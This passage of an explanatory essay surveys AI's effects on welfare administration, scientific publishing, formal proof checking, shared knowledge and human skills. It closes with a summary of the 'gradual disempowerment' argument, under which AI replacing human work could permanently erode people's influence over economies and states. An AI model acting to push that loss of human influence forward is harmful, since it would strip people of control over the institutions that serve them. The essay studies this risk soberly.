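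They also expect LLMs' weakness in rare situations to cause trouble in government offices, because a model may confidently apply its usual pattern where a good official would realise that the rule does not fit. But this weakness would not have caused Robodebt, because irregular work is extremely common among people on benefits. A model trained on real claims would probably have handled it better than a rule that treated everyone as earning the same amount every fortnight. An LLM would put people with rare circumstances most at risk, and because there are few of them, their complaints would be less likely to get wide press coverage.

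### Consistent decisions and easier appeals

Bullock, Hammond and Krier, whose 2025 paper Farrell and Shalizi criticise, argue that advanced AI could treat similar cases alike, whereas human officials are subjective and emotional. Officials do differ, and a claimant's income should not depend on which official decides the claim. But LLMs can also give very different answers when the same question is worded differently. Settling the matter would require measuring how often two officials decide the same claim differently, and how often two runs of a model do.

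Consistency is also of little use if the rule is wrong. Robodebt applied its rule consistently, so it made the same kind of error in hundreds of thousands of cases. After the government gave in, this consistency helped it work out whom to repay, because one method had produced the debts. If thousands of officials had each made their own mistakes, no single court case would have covered them all, and many victims would probably never have received a refund.

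LLMs could most clearly help claimants with appeals. Claimants found it almost impossible to understand from the documents how the department had calculated a debt. They also had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. A chatbot could have quickly explained averaging to Amato and drafted her appeal, but it could not have replaced lost payslips. The department had also already shown that it could lose individual appeals without changing the policy. Thousands of well-written appeals would have been harder to ignore, unless the department had used an LLM to answer them.

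An LLM could also help an agency find patterns in complaints, but this would have added little in the case of Robodebt. The pattern was obvious, and ministers already knew what people were complaining about. Approaches to the ombudsman about the benefits agency rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make such complaints harder to dismiss. It said agencies should consult frontline staff, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a clear way to challenge them. It also said the tribunal system should publish important rulings, and the government should consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little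 about its more powerful structural causes. The Commission thought much would depend on the government of the day, and on whether politicians stopped setting taxpayers against people on benefits.

The Robodebt royal commission also recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine. This would have worked well for Robodebt, because anyone who read the averaging rule could have tried it on a student who had worked for half the year and seen the error. An agency that used an LLM could publish its instructions to the model, but those would not show how the model would treat a particular claimant. Auditors would have to run many test claims through the model, including unusual ones, and repeat the tests whenever the agency changed the model or its instructions.

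## Scientific research

Scientists can make a name by finding mistakes in other people's work, but they seldom repeat studies to check them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of psychology studies are ever repeated. They also argue that the way universities reward scientists makes unreliable results more common, even if everyone is honest.

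### How honest labs come to use weak methods

Far more people apply for permanent research jobs than can get them, and counting an applicant's papers is quicker than reading them. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013. Journals also prefer results that support a new hypothesis, so a lab can publish more by running many small, quick studies, some of which will seem to find something by luck. If the lab's students then get more of the jobs, they bring this way of working with them.

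One such habit is using too few participants, which lowers a study's statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that power in his field was low. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011 and found that the average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement over time.

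To test whether rewards for publishing could produce this pattern without any cheating, they simulated 100 competing labs. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Each lab has a power W and puts in an effort e, between 1 and 100, to avoid errors. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

Effort also takes time, so at each step of the simulation a lab starts a study with probability

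h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

In the simulation, labs publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, an old lab closes. The simulation then draws ten labs at random, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new lab, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes.

These formulas show why carelessness spreads. Both labs below have a power of 80%:

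| | Careful lab (e = 75) | Quick lab (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | 5% | 20% |
| True findings per 100 new hypotheses tested | 8 | 8 |
| False findings per 100 new hypotheses tested | 4.5 | 18 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |
| Studies started per 100 steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Papers published per 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |

The quick lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers, so other labs are more likely to copy it. It also makes slightly more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true. In the simulation, effort kept falling and the share of false findings kept rising.

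Replication, or repeating a study to see whether the result holds, is the usual remedy. In some runs of Smaldino and McElreath's model, half of all studies were replications, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained from the original paper. Effort fell more slowly under these rules but still reached the minimum. Careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and ended up with the highest scores. When a system mainly rewards its top performers, the methods of those few labs keep spreading.

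In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, an independent team later rebuilt the simulation. This led Smaldino and McElreath (2023) to publish a correction, seven years after the original paper. Their program had ignored labs' replication rates in the runs where those rates were supposed to evolve. The paper's conclusions held, and the runs with a fixed replication rate did not depend on the faulty step.

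The simulation leaves out much of what keeps real scientists careful, such as their own standards and their colleagues' respect. Many hiring committees do read the papers. If journals also published negative findings, the quick lab in the example above would publish about 1.2 times as many papers as the careful lab, instead of two and a half times as many. Some journals now accept registered reports, for which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the results, whatever they are. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, negative results are much more common in these papers than in the general literature.

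Even so, the human baseline is poor. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. Some repeats may have failed because of chance or differences in procedure, so the failures don't show that all of those original findings were false.

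### More papers in better English

LLMs have reduced the time it takes to write up a study, whether the study is good or bad. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues measured how scientists' output changed. They used 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and noted how the wording changed. They then compared authors before and after their first apparently LLM-assisted paper with similar authors who showed no sign of using LLMs.

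Adopting an LLM was associated with a 36% increase in papers in an archive used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in one for biology, and 60% in one for social science and law. The increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This benefits people who had been spending extra time writing in a second language.

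The true effect may be smaller, because authors could only count as adopters once they had posted a paper, so their adoption dates would tend to fall in busy periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their method misses people who heavily edit LLM-generated text. They did not test whether the extra papers were correct.

Faster writing could increase the advantage of weak methods. Suppose one lab does careful studies that take ten months each, another does quick ones that take two, and each study takes two more months to write up. The quick lab publishes three papers for every one from the careful lab. If an LLM cuts the writing to half a month, the ratio rises to 4.2 (10.5 / 2.5). AI that sped up the careful experiments would have the opposite effect, so the effect depends largely on which part of the work AI makes faster.

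LLMs have also made good prose a less useful sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of preprint abstracts by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

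This is somewhat reassuring about peer review, because quality here is measured by the referees' own judgements, so elaborate LLM prose did not fool them into approving weak papers. But referees who can no longer roughly judge a paper by its style have to spend longer on each one, and they have more papers to read. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations. That would hurt many of the researchers whom LLMs had helped with their English.

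Editors could also use AI to check methods and claims, but a reviewing model might miss the same errors as the model that helped write the paper. The referees' scores come from one conference, and its papers predate the much stronger models of 2026, so the scores cannot show how well peer review is working now. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new approaches to keep peer review "afloat".

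### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

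To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted papers into numbers representing their content, as the studies of similar chatbot answers did, and compared how widely batches of AI papers and of other papers spread. The AI batches spread 4.63% less widely, and the AI papers clustered in areas where data was plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which may mean that many people were working on the same popular problem without engaging with each other's work.

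The comparison does not show that AI has made science 4.63% narrower. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists write them in addition to their other work, science as a whole need not narrow. It would narrow if AI drew people away from subjects with little data, which is plausible given the career rewards. A better baseline would be papers that share another popular tool, such as gene sequencing, since these may also cluster.

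Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded, although the advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Most of the data predates LLMs, and the results for LLMs are preliminary.

Other evidence is more favourable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs were 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI research tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends heavily on how scientists use AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, examined about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 for changes such as a loss of variety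 in topics.

These findings can all be true, since a biologist may use an LLM to find an obscure book and still choose to study the same well-documented protein as everyone else. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that AI narrows research, and the measured effect is small.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

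A lab's backlog of untested ideas can grow even as its research speeds up. Suppose a lab has ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has twenty and can test ten. It now learns more each month, but its backlog grows by ten ideas a month instead of two, and half its ideas go untested instead of a fifth. The lab has to choose more carefully what to test, and is more tempted to publish an idea on weak evidence.

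The survey did not measure how good the waiting ideas were, but in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that many seemed worth considering. About half the scientists also said AI encouraged them to take on safer projects, and picking the safer ones would be a poor way to choose from a longer list of ideas.

Checking AI's work takes time too. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours a week. These figures do not show whether they checked well enough. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required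 more expertise. Some presumably checked other answers outside the chat.

The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It also has no real baseline, because scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI. The survey is fair evidence that checking has become a more common bottleneck, but it does not show that more false findings are getting through.

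### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking has kept up much better. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. No referee could read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had checked it by computer a day after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that processed all 175,187 files, then tested the proof with a second, independently written checker. Neither check found an error.

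AI has made this kind of checking much faster. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it took about 20 years of human labour to write a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. AI here strengthens a correction mechanism while also increasing the number of results that need correcting.

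The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, that the computer verifies whatever statement is in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon come out, but a mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous.

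This risk was very small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had written and vetted the formal statement before there was a proof for it to fit. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement. Other cases are less settled. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

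In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the whole paper. Three papers without Lean code were retracted because they contained a sign error.

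The checking software can also have bugs, and Lean had one that could have allowed a false proof. The verifiers of the Riemann proof therefore used several independent checkers, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false proof. This leaves almost no doubt about the result.

A check also does not explain why a theorem is true. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began a guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written by hand. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in it, so AI can also help check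 mathematics that people write in the ordinary way.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to convert mathematics into code, but they think a rushed one would probably do "lasting damage".

Most sciences have nothing like Lean because their claims are about the world. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but a biologist also needs to know whether those assumptions hold in a living cell. Correcting the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes required a better way of preparing cells, which no proof checker could have provided. Someone who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated labs can run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments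 are much harder to automate.

AI could provide a partial check on published research by rerunning the statistical analysis of thousands of papers and catching arithmetic errors. But the analysis alone would not reveal that a study's volunteers were unusual, or that the lab had run nine other studies and never published them.

### Producing more and understanding less

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could leave scientists producing more while understanding less. They describe several illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because an AI system predicts it well. They may believe they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are considering only the ones that suit AI tools. And they may treat a tool as objective even though its training data and design reflect particular points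 of view.

A fluent summary of an unfamiliar field is more likely to mislead in this way than the Riemann proof, which mathematicians know they do not yet understand. A reader who follows every sentence of the summary may feel they have understood the subject. The survey also contains a hint of the illusion about hypotheses. Most of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI had broadened research agendas, yet about half said it steered their own work towards safer projects. But both answers could be accurate if AI helps people see more options and then makes the easy ones even easier.

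Codreanu and colleagues object that debates about such dangers have so far rested on little empirical evidence. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), one group of contributors offers a different reply, arguing that working with an LLM is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Scientists have always depended on colleagues whose methods they could not fully judge. Many also misunderstood their own tools, and Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that psychologists widely misunderstood statistical power. Illusions of understanding were therefore already common among scientists without AI.

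The comparison with colleagues works less well for science as a whole, because two labs usually have different colleagues but may well use the same model. An experiment could settle much of the dispute about individual scientists. Researchers could have scientists study an unfamiliar result with and without AI, ask how well they think they understand it, and then test them.

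## Shared knowledge and human skill

People outside science can also produce more with AI while understanding less. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug may never learn what caused it, and is unlikely to post the solution where others can find it. If enough people work this way, the shared knowledge that both people and AI draw on could shrink. Two older models of culture, neither about AI, explain how copying can cause this kind of problem.

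### When copying makes nobody better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves what works and risk harm in the process, for example by eating poison. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which is less risky than experimenting, but the information may be out of date.

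Suppose correct information is worth 1 point, finding it out costs 0.3, and the right answer has a 5% chance of changing each generation. Those who learn for themselves always end up with 0.7. The first copier does better, with 0.95 on average, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers also average 0.7. If c is the cost of learning and u the chance of change, the share of the population still learning for itself is then

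u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)] = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.95) = 12%

So 88% of the population in the model copies, and average success is exactly what it would be if nobody did. This is called Rogers' paradox. Rogers concluded that if human culture helps people, it must have some feature that the model lacks.

### How a group can lose a skill

Rogers' copiers reproduce what they see perfectly. In Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, copying is imperfect. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person in the group, and most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In each generation,

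change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much learners' results vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the original, and the next generation then copies that person. Variation helps for the same reason.

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. If the ratio is 7, the skill improves when there are more than about 616 learners (e raised to the power 7 − 0.577) and declines when there are fewer. If the ratio is 8, the threshold is about 1,700. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a ratio of 7 would still improve slowly, but one with a ratio of 8 would begin to decline.

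Henrich thought something like this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and Henrich estimates that 800 of them might have been learners of any one skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared, although stone tools improved slightly. Climate seems a poor explanation, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere colder and made bows, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. They also had contact with larger populations to the north.

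Other researchers dispute almost every part of this account. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only the loss of bone points as proven. Tasmanians made the points by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. This is easier than weaving baskets or building seaworthy bark canoes, which they still did after the points disappeared. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs.

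Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size and other possible influences on the complexity of a society's technology. Six found no effect of population size. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, objects that several of these studies counted only the members of each group, although the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge with them. The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

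The experimental evidence is mixed. The knot-tying study that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe supports the theory, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. Designs improved when participants each learned from one earlier participant, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because people could not keep that many designs in mind.

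Henrich's equation therefore describes a loss of skill that could happen, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it has. If the equation is roughly right, AI would mainly threaten rare skills. Halving the number of learners always lowers the rate of improvement by the same amount (0.69β). A profession with a million members could lose 99% of them and still have 10,000, well above the threshold of 1,700, but a specialty with 2,000 members would fall below the threshold if it lost a fifth of them. AI could also lower the threshold by teaching people better, which would reduce α.

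### AI that learns from AI

Language models can lose knowledge in a similar way if developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degenerate after several rounds of such training, losing rare content first. They called this model collapse. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original human text and add the new text to it.

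Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much human text is needed to preserve rare words when models are trained on other models' output. Le trained a very simple word-predicting model on part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, trained a new model on text the first one generated, and repeated this for 12 generations. The table shows how many of the original rare words remained in the training text at the end.

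| Text used to train each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% new human text | 49% |
| 30% new human text | 75% |
| 50% new human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

The simple model lost words almost exactly as random sampling would. If a word appears on average once in every 30,000 words, a sample of 30,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it, and once the word is gone, only human text can bring it back.

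Selecting text badly makes the loss much worse. Le ran a similar experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from 2022. When each generation trained on a random half of the previous one's output, 57% of the rare words survived ten generations. When each trained on the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% survived.

Copied knowledge can also go out of date, as in Rogers' model. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and gave each a 40% chance of moving between model generations. When 30% of the training text was new and each model was trained starting from the previous one, the final models gave an outdated city for 21% of the people. With entirely new text, they gave an outdated city for at most 3%.

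These models are tiny, and the leading models have improved enormously since 2024 even though the internet now contains far more AI-written text. Developers can therefore avoid model collapse, as long as people keep writing down what they find out.

### Who still finds things out

People may have less reason to do so when they can ask an AI. Le combines this with Rogers' model by assuming that people either find out a fact themselves or ask an AI that learned from what people wrote earlier. With the same numbers as before, people do well at first, because the AI has learned from a population that mostly found things out for themselves. Then more people ask the AI and fewer investigate, until the AI is right only 70% of the time and average success is back at 0.7. If AI writes 60% of the training text directly, the share of people who must keep investigating rises from 12% to 31%.

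Even here, AI leaves people no worse off than they were without it, and under more realistic assumptions they do better. If the effort of finding out varies evenly between 0 and 0.6 and AI writes 30% of the text, average success settles at 0.84, and the people who find learning hardest gain most. If finding out takes everyone an effort of 0.3 but checking an AI answer takes only 0.05, average success reaches 0.93. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses similar simulations, and Le reports that the paradox disappears there too when people can reject a bad AI answer and learn for themselves. Nobody has tested this with real users, but the simulations suggest that a chatbot that links to good sources does more for shared knowledge than one that merely sounds sure.

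In other models, AI can leave people worse off. Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, as quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). In Peterson's model, people choose between the full range of information and a cheaper AI version that leaves out unusual ideas. When the AI version is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it has no price advantage. That result depends on AI omitting the unusual ideas and on people being slow to notice what they are missing.

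*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes a more drastic argument. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. It assumes that knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge, and that people who work on a case add a little to general knowledge but do the work for their own benefit. For example, a programmer who solves a rare bug benefits mainly from having a working system, even if a public explanation would help thousands of others.

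AI in the basic model gives advice only about particular cases. Better advice means people put less effort into their own cases, so they also contribute less general knowledge. Meanwhile, the world changes and old knowledge loses value:

next stock = 1 / [1 / (stock + contributions) + drift]

The stock here is the precision of what people collectively know, and drift is how much the world changes. Suppose the stock is 4, people contribute 1 and drift is 0.05. The next stock is 1 / (1 / (4 + 1) + 0.05) = 4, so knowledge is stable. If AI permanently halves contributions to 0.5, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9, which is a serious loss but far from total.

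Knowledge disappears altogether only if effort keeps falling. This can happen because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own cases, so they put in even less effort. But the condition that Acemoglu and colleagues derive implies that when knowledge is already scarce, a 10% fall in the reward for effort has to reduce effort by more than a third. If effort falls by less than that, knowledge may shrink but cannot disappear.

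Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this response. It probably varies a lot. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may be content to stop learning about them. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model also treats everyone as identical and has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who teach younger ones.

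The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is even more doubtful. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI-written proofs also add to mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that generates new knowledge, and find that some knowledge then survives even in the worst case. They still expect similar dangers if AI is an imperfect substitute for human investigation.

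Their model implies that beyond some point, more accurate AI can make society worse off, so a regulator might want to limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically unrealistic because no developer wants to sell a worse product. A better option is to make it easier for people to share what they learn, which always helps in the model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning in their model, while replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

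### Evidence from websites and hospitals

The clearest sign that people are sharing less knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general decline in online forums is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Activity has continued to fall since then.

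Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge. The site may already have had answers to many of the missing questions. Programmers may also be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on their companies' internal pages. Outsiders could not search it there, but that would be a smaller loss than if the reasoning had stopped.

If the theory of knowledge collapse is right, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing. So far the opposite has happened in programming, where AI systems have become far better at writing code while Stack Overflow has shrunk. One likely reason is that developers can run code to see whether it works, which gives a model information that no human had to write down. Advice on how a particular council treats planning applications can't be tested this way, so it would get worse by more if local people stopped posting about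 their experiences.

The evidence on Wikipedia is less clear. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed both AI summaries in search results and social media. Someone who reads an AI summary of a Wikipedia article still benefits from the article. But volunteer editors start out as readers, so fewer visitors now could mean fewer editors later, though we can't tell from page views whether that is happening.

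AI may also weaken skills that people already have. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study covered only colonoscopies the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

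If AI caused this, it did so quickly, and not in the way Henrich's model describes, where skills fade as new people learn them. These were the same doctors, who may have become less attentive without AI to prompt them. With practice, they might recover just as quickly. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. The study also doesn't show that patients are worse off overall. If a hospital always uses AI, it matters little that its doctors are slightly worse without it, unless the system fails or a patient has a kind of growth it wasn't trained to find.

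Evidence about other skills is thinner. Kallel and El Louadi describe a small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who had written essays with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the experiment was short and the task artificial. They also cite workplace studies in which AI helped people, especially less experienced staff, finish faster. It is unknown whether those people use the time saved to learn something else.

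### When people learn from machines

AI can also teach people new skills. In the experiment with networks of links described earlier, people learned a strategy from machines and often kept using it after the machines were gone. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that this happens only if the strategy is hard for people to discover, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

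Their experiment met all three. The best possible score was 2,650 points, compared with 2,000 for someone who avoided losses, and learners could see each possible teacher's score. About 87% chose the highest scorer, and in the first generation of learners 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Populations that had started with machines outscored the others, but their lead shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

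The researchers had trouble designing a task that met the conditions. In pilot tests, people found the simpler strategies without help and could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. In computer simulations, strategies died out after the machines were removed if they were hard to pass on or if their advantage was hard to see. AlphaFold fails the second condition, since biologists gain knowledge about proteins from its predictions but have not learned the skill of making them. Without the tool, they could not predict new structures as accurately.

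Go meets the conditions much better, which may be why professionals learned so much from AlphaGo. Players can see who wins, replay the moves and discuss why they worked. Chess grandmasters have learned ideas from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. But Brinkmann and colleagues consider games a rare case, and most AI systems do not teach people strategies that are new to human culture.

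Go and chess players also have a strong reason to learn, because they have to compete without AI. A doctor whose hospital always provides AI has much less reason to stay good at spotting growths alone. The hospital could give its doctors a reason by regularly testing them on recorded colonoscopies without AI and showing them what they missed.

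## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

A hospital has to listen to its doctors partly because it cannot run without them. If AI could do their work, they would lose some of their influence over the hospital along with their skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They argue that this loss could become permanent even if no AI system ever seeks power and AI abilities never jump suddenly.

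### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument's first premise is that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. The second is that they do so both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, think and consent.

Institutions' need for people is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Companies must pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states extended schooling and political rights. Even an ideology needs living followers, which limits how much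 it can harm them.

An institution's dependence on people protects them only weakly. Mao's government depended on peasants for grain and still took so much that tens of millions starved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done appalling things while relying on people, and claim only that an institution that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses.

### How AI could remove the need for people

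The third premise is that people lose both kinds of influence if institutions rely less on their work and thought. A strike achieves little if software can replace the strikers, and people without wages have little say over what companies produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but AI can increasingly make that decision too.

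Competition pushes institutions to rely less on people, even if nobody wants the overall result. A firm that has people review every decision may lose business to one that does not. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

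The fourth premise is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Social media feeds that promote insults because people reply to them are a mild example.

Fifth, a loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on the government's payments and it no longer needs their taxes.

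Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps even rich, but decide less and less. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The argument rests mostly on theory and historical examples, so its strength depends largely on how well those examples apply to AI.

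### States that live on oil

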